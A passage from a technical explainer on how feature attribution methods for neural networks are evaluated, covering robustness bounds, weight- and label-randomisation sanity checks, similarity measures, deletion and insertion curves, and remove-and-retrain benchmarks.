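In the recipe, L = 1 and d = 2, so moving from (1.01, 1) to (0.99, 1) can change the Shapley values by at most 0.057. They change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.495, 0.495), a distance of 0.007, while the gradient changes by 1.41 over the same step.

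The bound for model changes is useful when an engineer compresses a model. If the compressed model's output is always within 0.001 of the original's and there are 20 features, the Shapley values can change by at most 0.009. The gradient has no such limit, because adding a ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 5,000 to the output can change the slope by as much as 5.

For images, the bounds are too loose to be useful. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, counting each colour value separately, so 2√d is 776. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often far above the changes they observe, because the bounds cover the worst case anywhere in the input space.

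The trade-off with conditional sampling is that a change in the present features also changes the likely values of the absent ones, which adds a term to the bound for input changes. For two standardised normal features and a model that outputs probabilities, this term raises L by 2.1 if the features' correlation is 0.8 and by 10 if it is 0.99.

On the other hand, conditional sampling is more robust to changes in the model, because only differences in output on realistic inputs affect the scores. In the salary example, A and B give the same outputs on those inputs, so they get the same conditional scores. Marginal sampling and a fixed reference also take into account impossible applicants whose monthly and annual salaries don't match, and the outputs of A and B can differ by any amount for these applicants.

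These bounds don't distinguish between the methods that share the factor 2√d. Lin and colleagues do find a difference when they limit the total squared change in the outputs over all feature sets instead of the largest single change. With 20 features, the worst-case multipliers are 0.002 for Banzhaf values, 0.32 for Shapley values and 4.6 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out depends on only 21 outputs, one of which (the output for the complete input) affects every score, whereas Banzhaf values spread each score over more than a million outputs. However, Banzhaf values lack completeness. Among the methods that have it and satisfy a basic limit on the size of each score, Shapley values have the lowest multiplier.

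In all these bounds, much of the robustness comes from the model. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by penalizing large weights more heavily during training, which tends to lower L. Shapley values then changed less when the input changed, both on a tabular wine dataset and on MNIST digits.

### When the attribution is right to change

If robustness depends so much on the model, a low score may reveal little about the attribution method. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Rethinking Robustness*. They argue that small changes to an input can substantially change a model's output, and that an attribution method shouldn't score lower for reflecting that change. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each value of an image changed the predicted class in about half of the copies. With noise of up to 0.06, the class changed in 85% of them.

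If a method satisfies completeness and its reference is fixed, the sum of its scores must change by exactly as much as the output does. The straight-line distance between the attributions for x and x′ is then at least |f(x) − f(x′)| / √d. A robustness score that ignores the change in output therefore penalises Integrated Gradients for satisfying completeness.

Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing x only with inputs that the model treats as similar. An input x̃ qualifies if it is close to x and the logit of the predicted class differs by at most δ. Their score is the average distance between the attributions:

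OSR = average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖ over similar inputs x̃

To find such inputs, they trained a small image generator for each image. They tested eight attribution methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and chest X-rays, using an accurate and an inaccurate network for each dataset. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, but an existing sensitivity score did not. On CIFAR-10, for example, the sensitivity score placed Integrated Gradients last for the accurate network and fourth for the inaccurate one.

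A stable ranking is weak evidence that OSR measures the right thing, because the formula doesn't rescale the attributions, which gives methods with small attributions an advantage on any network. The existing score already compares only images with the same predicted class, so it takes more account of the output than the general objection suggests.

The experiments set δ at 5 logits, which is a loose standard for similarity. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 lowers a prediction's confidence from 99.9% to 87%. On a digit image with 784 pixels, a fall of that size also means that the scores of any method that satisfies completeness must change by at least 5/28, or 0.18. Kiourti and colleagues chose a high value to include as many similar images as possible, but it also lets in some of the changes in prediction that they set out to exclude.

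The generator's training objective, as printed, also conflicts with the definition. The definition requires the logit to differ by at most δ, but the objective penalises an image whose logit falls by less than δ and adds no penalty for a larger fall. This may be a misprint, since the paper's plots show images within the limit.

A stricter δ would not solve the problem either. In the recipe, (1.01, 1) and (0.99, 1) count as similar by any reasonable standard, yet the gradient correctly reverses between them. OSR compares the outputs for two inputs, which can be the same even when the slopes that the gradient describes are different.

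The objection is therefore correct about what robustness scores can prove, and OSR only partly addresses it. Kiourti and colleagues' own results also support the objection. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by their score but had the lowest faithfulness, while Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were less robust and more faithful. However, their faithfulness test sets features to a reference value, which favours methods that use one.

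In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) treat instability as a warning to the user instead of a fault in the method. They describe two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels who get the same diagnosis but different top features, because the border between the two possible diagnoses winds back and forth near them. Their procedure assigns more uncertainty to an attribution where that border is more complex.

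This detects only instability near a complicated border. For example, a classifier that outputs x + 0.01·sin(100x) for inputs between 0 and 1 and changes its decision at 0.5 has a single border point, but its slope oscillates between 0 and 2.

Even when an attribution should change with the input, it can be useless to someone who doesn't know the input exactly. Suppose a cook has one egg and about one cup of flour, measured to within 0.02 cups. The cook can't tell whether the gradient is (0, 1) or (1, 0). SmoothGrad with σ = 0.02 gives (0.36, 0.64) at 1.01 cups and (0.64, 0.36) at 0.99. The top ingredient still changes, but either attribution would show the cook that both ingredients are close to running out.

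## Randomisation tests

An attribution can also change too little when the network changes. If someone replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and the attribution map for a photograph stays the same, the map can't have depended on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues built two sanity checks on this idea. A sound method should pass both, but a method that returned new random scores on every run would pass too.

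### The two tests

One test randomises the network's weights. The experimenter computes the attribution for an input, replaces the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, and computes the attribution again for the same input and class. The experimenter then repeats this for each layer below, keeping the earlier layers random, until the whole network is random. In a variant, the experimenter randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which shows which layers the attribution depends on.

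In the other test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 8, and trains a new network of the same design until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can only do this by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The experimenter then compares its attributions with those of the network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a scan's attribution map is the same for both networks, it does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

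The weight test randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. Both tests were also run on a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. The new weights came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. Maps were compared by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and for ImageNet also by the structural similarity index (SSIM) and the correlation of histograms of gradients. As a calibration, the gradient maps of 50 photographs were compared with maps of noise, and the average of each of the four measures was within 0.002 of zero.

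The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers had random weights. For one network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map looked virtually the same after every weight had become random. Shuffling the labels visibly changed the guided backpropagation maps of digits, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

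The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on the similarity measure. With random weights in several blocks of Inception, the maps still showed the outline of a bird and were still similar to the originals by SSIM, histograms of gradients and the rank correlation of absolute scores. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation of signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

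The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying one image by two unrelated random vectors, and the image's structure dominated both products. The same happens in a linear model with random weights. Its gradient is white noise, but Integrated Gradients with a black reference multiplies the photograph by that noise, which gives a grainy copy.

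### Why an edge detector can pass for an explanation

An edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply in a picture, without using any model. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked most like the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants, which were the methods least affected by randomisation.

Despite this resemblance, a map may still be correct, because a classifier may well rely on edges, which a faithful map would then highlight. The comparison shows only that viewers can't tell from a map's convincing appearance whether it depends on the model, so testing this requires changing the model.

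Adebayo and colleagues also show how the gradients of an untrained network can show edges. Their example is a single layer that slides a small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active neurons. In an even area, the neurons are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, only some of the neurons are active, so the gradient changes there.

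A single row of pixels is enough to show this. Suppose the brightness is 5 on the left and 1 on the right, and each neuron computes the brightness of its own pixel, plus twice that of the pixel to the right, minus twice that of the pixel to the left.

| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's total input | 5 | 5 | −3 | −7 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

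The gradient is 1 throughout both even areas and differs only around the edge. Another random filter would give other numbers, but they would still be irregular only around the edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. If so, even a method that passes the tests could produce recognisable outlines from a network that has learned nothing.

### Integrated Gradients with and without signs

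Two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients disputed the result for their method. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded to an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had reported that random networks produced maps similar to those of trained ones. They argued that this finding arose because the experimenters had dropped the signs of the scores and counted pixels that must score zero whatever the network does.

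With a black reference, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Two maps of the same digit therefore share a large block of zeros. Once the signs are gone, zero is the lowest possible score, so these pixels share the bottom of both rankings. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are unrelated, the rank correlation works out as

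ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

The correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. If the signs are kept, the zeros rank between the positive and negative scores and no longer create a correlation. Sundararajan and Taly measured the effect on 50 images of digits.

| Integrated Gradients scores compared | Rank correlation after randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | close to 1 |
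| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | about 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | about 0 |

The 0.4 in the middle row is what chance would give. When images of digits were multiplied by random vectors, the absolute values of the products had an average rank correlation of 0.42, because a bright pixel tends to get a large score whatever random number multiplies it.

Sundararajan and Taly call the high correlation an artefact of the reference. The correlation also describes the map accurately, since the image and the reference determine four fifths of it before the network runs. SSIM behaves similarly, because any window in which both maps are blank scores exactly 1.

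The two groups agree about the signed scores, and Adebayo and colleagues report in their later paper that the signed correlation falls to zero. They disagree about what people see. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a viewer could still mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one. Sundararajan and Taly show positive and negative scores in separate colours, and parts of a digit 8 visibly switch colour as the weights become random. They also point out that the scores add up to nearly zero for the randomised network, a change that disappears when software rescales each map to the full range of brightness. Both groups agree that how viewers interpret such maps needs more work.

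The signed scores of Integrated Gradients therefore pass the test, while a heatmap of their absolute values can fail it. The result depends on how the scores are presented as much as on the method, so the test should use the scores in the form that people will see.

Another option is to remove the multiplication by the input. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the weight test on Integrated Gradients with and without this step. On Inception, SSIM was about half as high without the multiplication, and the maps looked random once three layers had random weights. Without the multiplication, though, the method measures rates of change instead of contributions, as in the investment example, and the scores no longer have completeness.

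### Results that depend on the task

A map can stay the same after randomisation because it is correct for both the trained and the randomised network. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit, and an untrained one will also respond mainly to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the same may be true of ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object.

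They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter tests it on. To measure the effect of the model alone, they average over tasks:

effect on input x = Σₜ P(t | x) · [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)]

S is the attribution map, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, and M′ is a model with random weights. P(t | x) is the probability that image x came from task t. The original test uses only the term for the standard task.

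Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image from an untrained one. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In the third, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one of the two determining the label. On all these tasks, the guided backpropagation maps of the trained and untrained networks were clearly different. For the espresso and baboon, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the untrained network's map covered both.

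This disproves the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute a claim that the maps never change. The result is also compatible with Sixt and colleagues' finding that later layers have little influence on these maps, because Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, and the earlier layers could have learned to respond less to the baboon.

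The original result still matters to people who use guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs, because they could get the same map from a network that had learned nothing. But a failure on such photographs doesn't show that the method would fail on pictures with several objects. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by including images in which the trained and untrained networks should use different regions.

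Results can also differ between images and text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences and then randomised its weights layer by layer. The median cosine similarity between the original and new attributions was near zero, whether or not Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input. They explain that a word's score is a sum over the many numbers in its word vector. With random weights, positive and negative terms tend to cancel, so the input has little effect on the score. In an image, each pixel has its own score, so dark pixels still score near zero.

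The paper concludes that attributions are more sensitive to random weights on text than on images. However, it uses SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text. The appendix reports rank correlation for both, and the median was near zero for images as well. The difference may therefore come mostly from SSIM, which picks up outlines that a viewer would also notice.

### Noise gets the best score

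SSIM has a more serious weakness as a measure for this test. Binder and colleagues prove that an attribution map made of pure noise gets an almost perfect result. For each window, the SSIM formula is a product of two fractions. The first compares the maps' average scores and can't exceed 1 in size, because 2μ₁μ₂ is never larger than μ₁² + μ₂². The second is

(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)

where the covariance σ₁₂ measures how far the two maps rise and fall together. If the covariance isn't negative, this fraction is smallest when it is zero, and SSIM is then at most

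c₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)

If the scores run from 0 to 1, c₂ has its usual value of 0.0009, and both maps have a variance of 0.04, the limit is 0.011. In the weight test, low similarity counts as a good result, and any two unrelated maps reach this limit, including maps that have nothing to do with the image or the model.

Noise can also improve the randomisation test score of a method that ignores the model. Suppose a method returns the same edge map for every network and adds fresh noise each time. Without the noise, the SSIM between the maps for two networks is 1 and the method fails the test. SSIM falls to about 0.5 if the noise has the same variance as the edge map, and to about 0.1 if it has nine times the variance, although the maps still contain no information about the network.

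Other measures have the same problem. Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for rank correlation, which is zero for unrelated rankings. They also consider the average squared difference between two maps, each scaled to an average squared score of 1. This difference is 2 for unrelated maps with an average score of zero. In their experiments, it was close to 2 for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, as it would be for noise.

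The same network and image always produce the same gradient map, so the map isn't random in the way the added noise is. But in a deep ReLU network, the gradients resemble noise, and two maps can be uncorrelated just because both are irregular. Low similarity therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the change in weights and how much from this irregularity. High similarity is harder to attribute to irregularity, because noise doesn't make two maps alike.

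### What random top layers leave in place

Attribution maps can correctly remain very similar after randomisation. When only the top layers have random weights, areas of the image that don't affect the lower layers' output should stay blank, as Binder and colleagues argued with the example of the lake.

They add an argument about the areas that aren't blank. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives input from two groups of neurons, and every activity in one group is at least K times as large as any in the other. The weights are normally distributed with mean zero. If the strong group pushes the neuron up, the probability that the weak group pushes it up at least as much is no greater than

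½ − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(number of weak neurons / number of strong neurons)

With K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. With nine times as many weak neurons as strong ones, it is about 9%. Image regions that strongly excite the lower layers will therefore probably still dominate the output, and will then also tend to dominate the attribution for methods such as gradient × input, Shapley values and LRP.

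The proof covers a single neuron, and the evidence for whole networks is mainly example maps. The proof also establishes little about the signs of the scores. A strong input is as likely to push a randomly weighted neuron down as up, so the signed scores should change even if the same regions stay prominent. This is another reason to keep the signs when running the test.

Skip connections preserve more of the attribution map because they bypass the random weights. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34. The 1,000 class logits correlated strongly with their old values, and the LRP map was almost the same. When they split the map by path, the part from the skip connection had hardly changed, while the part from the random weights had changed a lot. If a logit of 5 consists of 4 from the skip connection and 1 from the weighted path, and random weights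 turn the 1 into −0.5, the new logit is 3.5, and a faithful attribution should still show where the 4 came from.

These arguments explain some similarity in the early steps of the test, when many layers are still trained. They are weaker at the last step, when every layer has random weights. Two faithful maps could still share blank areas, because a black pixel coded as zero adds nothing to any neuron's total input, whatever the weights. But shared blank areas can't justify an almost identical map, like the one for the X-ray.

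Binder and colleagues accept that an attribution should change when the model's parameters do. They conclude that researchers can use the similarity score to check whether randomisation had an effect, but shouldn't use it to rank methods that all pass. They also question what a ranking would mean in practice, because nobody deploys a classifier with random upper layers.

### Attempts to repair the test

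Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two new versions of the weight test. (Two of the paper's four authors, Weber and Lapuschkin, also worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues.)

The smooth model parameter randomisation test (smooth MPRT) uses averaging to reduce noise in the attributions. It makes 50 noisy copies of the input, averages their attributions for the trained network and for the randomised network, and compares the two averages. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, so no trained lower layers remain to affect the attribution map.

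As expected, averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse, because their maps before and after randomisation became more alike. The result for guided backpropagation hardly changed, and most of the gap between methods remained. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of that gap. But some noise may survive the averaging, and SSIM may favour certain methods for other reasons.

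Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps at all. It measures how complex each one is and calculates the relative increase after all the weights become random:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

The complexity ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution scores, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Suppose the trained network's attribution scores fall into four bins in shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the random network's are spread evenly across the four. The entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39, and the test score is the relative increase, 0.47. A higher test score counts as better, on the assumption that a random network should produce a less orderly map.

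Comparing a map's complexity before and after randomisation removes the advantage of noise, because a map of pure noise is equally complex both times and scores about zero. But the complexity is calculated from a histogram of the attribution scores, which doesn't record where in the picture they are. If randomisation moved the highlighted area from a dog to a patch of grass of the same size, the histogram could stay the same and the method would score zero, even though its map had changed completely. The result also depends on the number of bins and, as Hedström and colleagues note, possibly on the size of the object in the picture.

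They tested ten attribution methods and a set of random scores on four combinations of network and dataset. The new ranking often differed sharply from the original one, with guided backpropagation now ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best in every setting. Random scores did worse than under the original test, but in some settings ε-LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below them.

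Hedström and colleagues scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give nearly the same results after a slight disturbance of the inputs or the model, and different results after a severe one. Across 16 comparisons, the average score was 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original MPRT. Each new version scored higher than the original in 12 comparisons. The improvements are small, and a test can score well without measuring faithfulness.

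Hedström and colleagues also report that the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no form of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend, including guided backpropagation, the clearest failure in the original study. The yes-or-no form avoids unfair rankings, but its threshold is so low that it rules out almost no methods. An experimenter could set a higher threshold by running an edge detector through the same test, since a method depends little on the model if its maps change little more than the edge detector's.

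### How people use the tests now

Randomisation tests are now routinely required. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, asks developers to document a sanity check of their explanation method and to justify its design for their application. Its example is the label test. If the original and retrained networks produce very similar heatmaps, the method is, according to the catalogue, probably closer to an edge detector than to an explanation. Yona and Greenfeld's argument gives another possible reason for the similarity when the images contain a single object.

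Computing time also affects which version people choose. The weight test needs a new attribution for every step of the randomisation, while Efficient MPRT needs only two per image. For this reason, *REPEAT* (2024), which estimates how uncertain attributions are, uses Efficient MPRT on a ResNet-50 and an image transformer. The test was not designed for uncertainty estimates, but *REPEAT* applies it to them instead of to the attributions.

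Whether scores are signed or absolute can affect the result of a randomisation test. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting weather forecasting models that offers gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, and discusses sanity checks in an appendix. The tool displays signed maps but ranks the input variables by their share of the total absolute score. Random weights would scramble the signs in the maps but could leave much of the ranking in place. For example, if one variable is typically twice as far from its reference value as another, random gradients alone would give it about two thirds of their combined absolute score.

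Lucatelli and colleagues apply the tool to a forecast made as Hurricane Laura moved inland in 2020. For temperature, which the model predicted well, the temperature six hours earlier dominates the ranking. For rainfall, which it predicted badly, the ranking is fairly flat, and they suggest that the model may be relying on large-scale weather patterns instead of moisture and wind. They present this as a hypothesis to test. A randomised copy of the model would be a useful comparison, because random gradients would also give a fairly flat ranking if all the variables were about equally far from their reference values. The temperature result may also have another explanation. Some forecasting models predict only the change since the latest observation and add it to that observation. In such a model, the earlier temperature could dominate even with random weights, because it reaches the output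 through what is effectively a skip connection.

The choice of similarity measure can also decide the outcome for methods that give only positive scores. Suppose an image transformer divides a photograph into 196 patches, whose scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If randomising the weights replaces these scores with unrelated ones that have the same mean and standard deviation, the cosine similarity between the two maps is still about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96, but the overlap of the ten top-scoring patches falls to the 5% expected by chance. The cosine is high only because every score is close to 1 in both maps, and subtracting each map's mean first would reduce it to about zero.

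## Tests by removing features and by planting a known answer

A method that passes the randomisation tests may still give high scores to the wrong features. Experimenters check for this by removing the highest-scoring features and measuring how the output changes, or by training a model whose important features they already know. Removal tests work on any model, but their results depend heavily on what replaces the removed features and on whether the experimenter retrains the model.

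### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test starts by ranking the features of one input by their attribution scores. The experimenter replaces the top feature with a fill value, runs the model and records the output, then replaces the next feature as well, and so on down the list. With a good attribution, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the real values in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give a common formula for turning a deletion curve into one number:

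deletion score = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [ f(x) − f(x with the top k features replaced) ]

Here k runs from 1 to L, the number of steps. Experimenters average the result over many inputs, and a higher score is better.

The value used to replace removed features can change which attribution method scores better. Suppose a model computes f = 10x₁ + 20x₂ + 10x₃ from the brightness of three regions of a picture, where 0 is black and 1 is white. For a picture with brightness (0.9, 0.6, 0.5), the output is 26. From most to least important, method A ranks the regions 1, 2, 3 and method B ranks them 2, 1, 3.

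| Fill | Fall in output after each step, A | Score, A | Fall in output after each step, B | Score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 9, 21, 26 | 14 | 12, 21, 26 | 14.75 |
| Grey (0.5) | 4, 6, 6 | 4 | 2, 6, 6 | 3.5 |

Method B does better when the test replaces deleted regions with black, and method A does better when it replaces them with grey, but neither method is wrong. Integrated Gradients ranks the regions as B does if its reference input is black, and as A does if its reference is grey. A deletion test favours methods that represent an absent feature the same way the test does. The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues, for example, set deleted features to their averages, which favoured methods that do the same.

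Interactions between features cause a different problem. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) points out that when either of two features is enough to produce the output, as in the earlier max(x₁, x₂) example, a deletion test makes the feature removed first look useless, while an insertion test credits the feature added first with the entire output.

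### How consistent the scores are

Tomsett and colleagues measured how much such details matter on a real network. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, and scored four methods: the size of the gradient, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition and a version of SHAP for neural networks. They used an edge detector as a control. They removed up to 100 pixels, one at a time, and replaced each with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

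Gradient × input came first with the average colour, and SHAP came first with random colours. Tomsett and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, so the output should fall slowly if the attribution is good. This reversed the ranking, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best, SHAP third and gradient × input last.

An edge detector uses no information about the network, so its success must come from the test. It gives its lowest scores to large even areas, and replacing part of a clear sky with average colour removes little that a classifier needs. Gradient × input and SHAP are at a disadvantage because their lowest scores are strongly negative, so the test begins by removing pixels that matter a good deal.

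The averages also hide large differences between images. Krippendorff's alpha measures whether a test ranks the methods in the same order on every image:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and about 0 if the orders are random. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.65 are unreliable, and the values here ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. A low alpha means that a method's average rank poorly predicts how it will do on the next image. It doesn't prove that the test is wrong, because one method could really be better for frogs and another for trucks.

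Tomsett and colleagues also compared the tests with one another. A third test, which they call faithfulness, replaces pixels one at a time and correlates the fall in output with each pixel's score. Its correlation with the highest-first deletion score ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the size of the gradient. Scores from the two deletion orders correlated at 0.11 to 0.77. These positive correlations mean that an attribution that does well on one deletion test for an image tends to do badly on the other, because a large fall in output is good when the highest-scored pixels are removed first and bad when the lowest-scored are. For some images, the output probably falls easily whichever pixels are removed, in which case both scores partly measure the image instead of the attribution.

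These results come from one network, and Tomsett and colleagues use them to illustrate that such scores can be unreliable. They advise developers to try several tests and several fills before claiming that a method is better.

### Removing features and retraining

A deletion curve can also fall because the model was not trained on partly erased images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) address this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a procedure called remove and retrain, or ROAR. They compute an attribution for every training and test image and replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. If the attribution method found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly.

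Retraining the network after removing pixels greatly changes the measured loss of accuracy. Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information, and most of the original drop occurred because the inputs were unfamiliar to the network.

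On ImageNet and on datasets of birds and food, removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every percentage. SmoothGrad also did worse than random. Only two variants did far better than random removal. One averages the squares of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients over those copies. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where accuracy stayed at its original level until 70% of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation were removed.

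The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR therefore measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than how well it explains a particular model. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only x₁ when x₂ would serve equally well. The correct attribution is to x₁, but when x₁ is removed, a new model can use x₂ and reach the same accuracy, so ROAR counts the correct attribution as a failure. This would happen with the monthly and annual salaries in the earlier example.

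Hooker and colleagues anticipate the problem of redundant features. They reply that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original model, and that testing many percentages of removed pixels should reveal a sudden drop once the last redundant copy is gone. This helps detect redundancy, but it doesn't credit the attribution method for identifying the copy the original model used.

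They also defend retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which contain information about the label. They ranked the other 12 as most important, which they consider the worst possible ranking, and removed features in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the four informative features.

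The example supports the objection. All 16 features in this dataset contain a share of the same random noise, and a least-squares model uses 12 of them to subtract that noise from the other four. In a smaller version, x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, so the best model is x₁ − x₂. The second feature has no information about the label, but the model depends on it, so replacing it with a constant spoils the output. Removal without retraining correctly reveals this dependence. Which features predict the label is a different question, and the ranking is the worst possible one for answering it.

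ROAR also evaluates only a method as a whole, not individual attributions, and it takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each altered version of a dataset.

### Why good methods can do worse than random

Redundancy can make a method look no better than random, but it doesn't readily explain a worse-than-random result. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of this result to the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores, which often show the object itself, remain even after 90% of the picture has been removed.

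Part of a cat can get a negative score for "cat" because of the softmax. Suppose a network gives equal logits to "cat", "dog" and "truck", and a patch of fur then adds 1 to the cat logit, 3 to the dog logit and nothing to the truck logit. The probability of "cat" falls from 33% to 11%, so the fur gets a negative score for "cat", even though it is still evidence against "truck". Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves the fur in place, and a retrained network can learn from it, whereas removing pixels at random would destroy most of it.

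Hooker and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they squared the scores before ranking, so that they also removed pixels with strongly negative scores early, the gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all went from worse than random to slightly better. Because the advantage was still small, the signs of the scores account for only part of the poor performance.

Cai and colleagues propose ranking pixels by absolute score, or reversing the test with keep and retrain, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the others. If the attribution method is good, the retrained network should have high accuracy. They also replace full retraining with brief fine-tuning. The version that needs the least compute freezes every layer of the original network except the last, which it trains on a tenth of the data. This makes the test about 100 times faster and, more importantly,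 leaves most of the model under examination intact.

They compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small image datasets. With ROAR at 90% removal, all three did worse than a random ranking, and Integrated Gradients came first on one dataset and last on another. When they kept the top pixels instead, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets. On ImageNet they ran the version that needs the least compute, both keeping the top pixels and, separately, removing those with the largest absolute scores. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves. A larger area is better, and a random ranking should score about zero.

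| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T, an image transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated Gradients averaged over many references | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients almost fails on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects can cancel along the straight line from the reference to the input. For f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the two features are equal at every point on the line, so the gradient is zero and both features score zero. Yet removing either one would raise the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise moves the points off the line, which may be why the noisy version does so well. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

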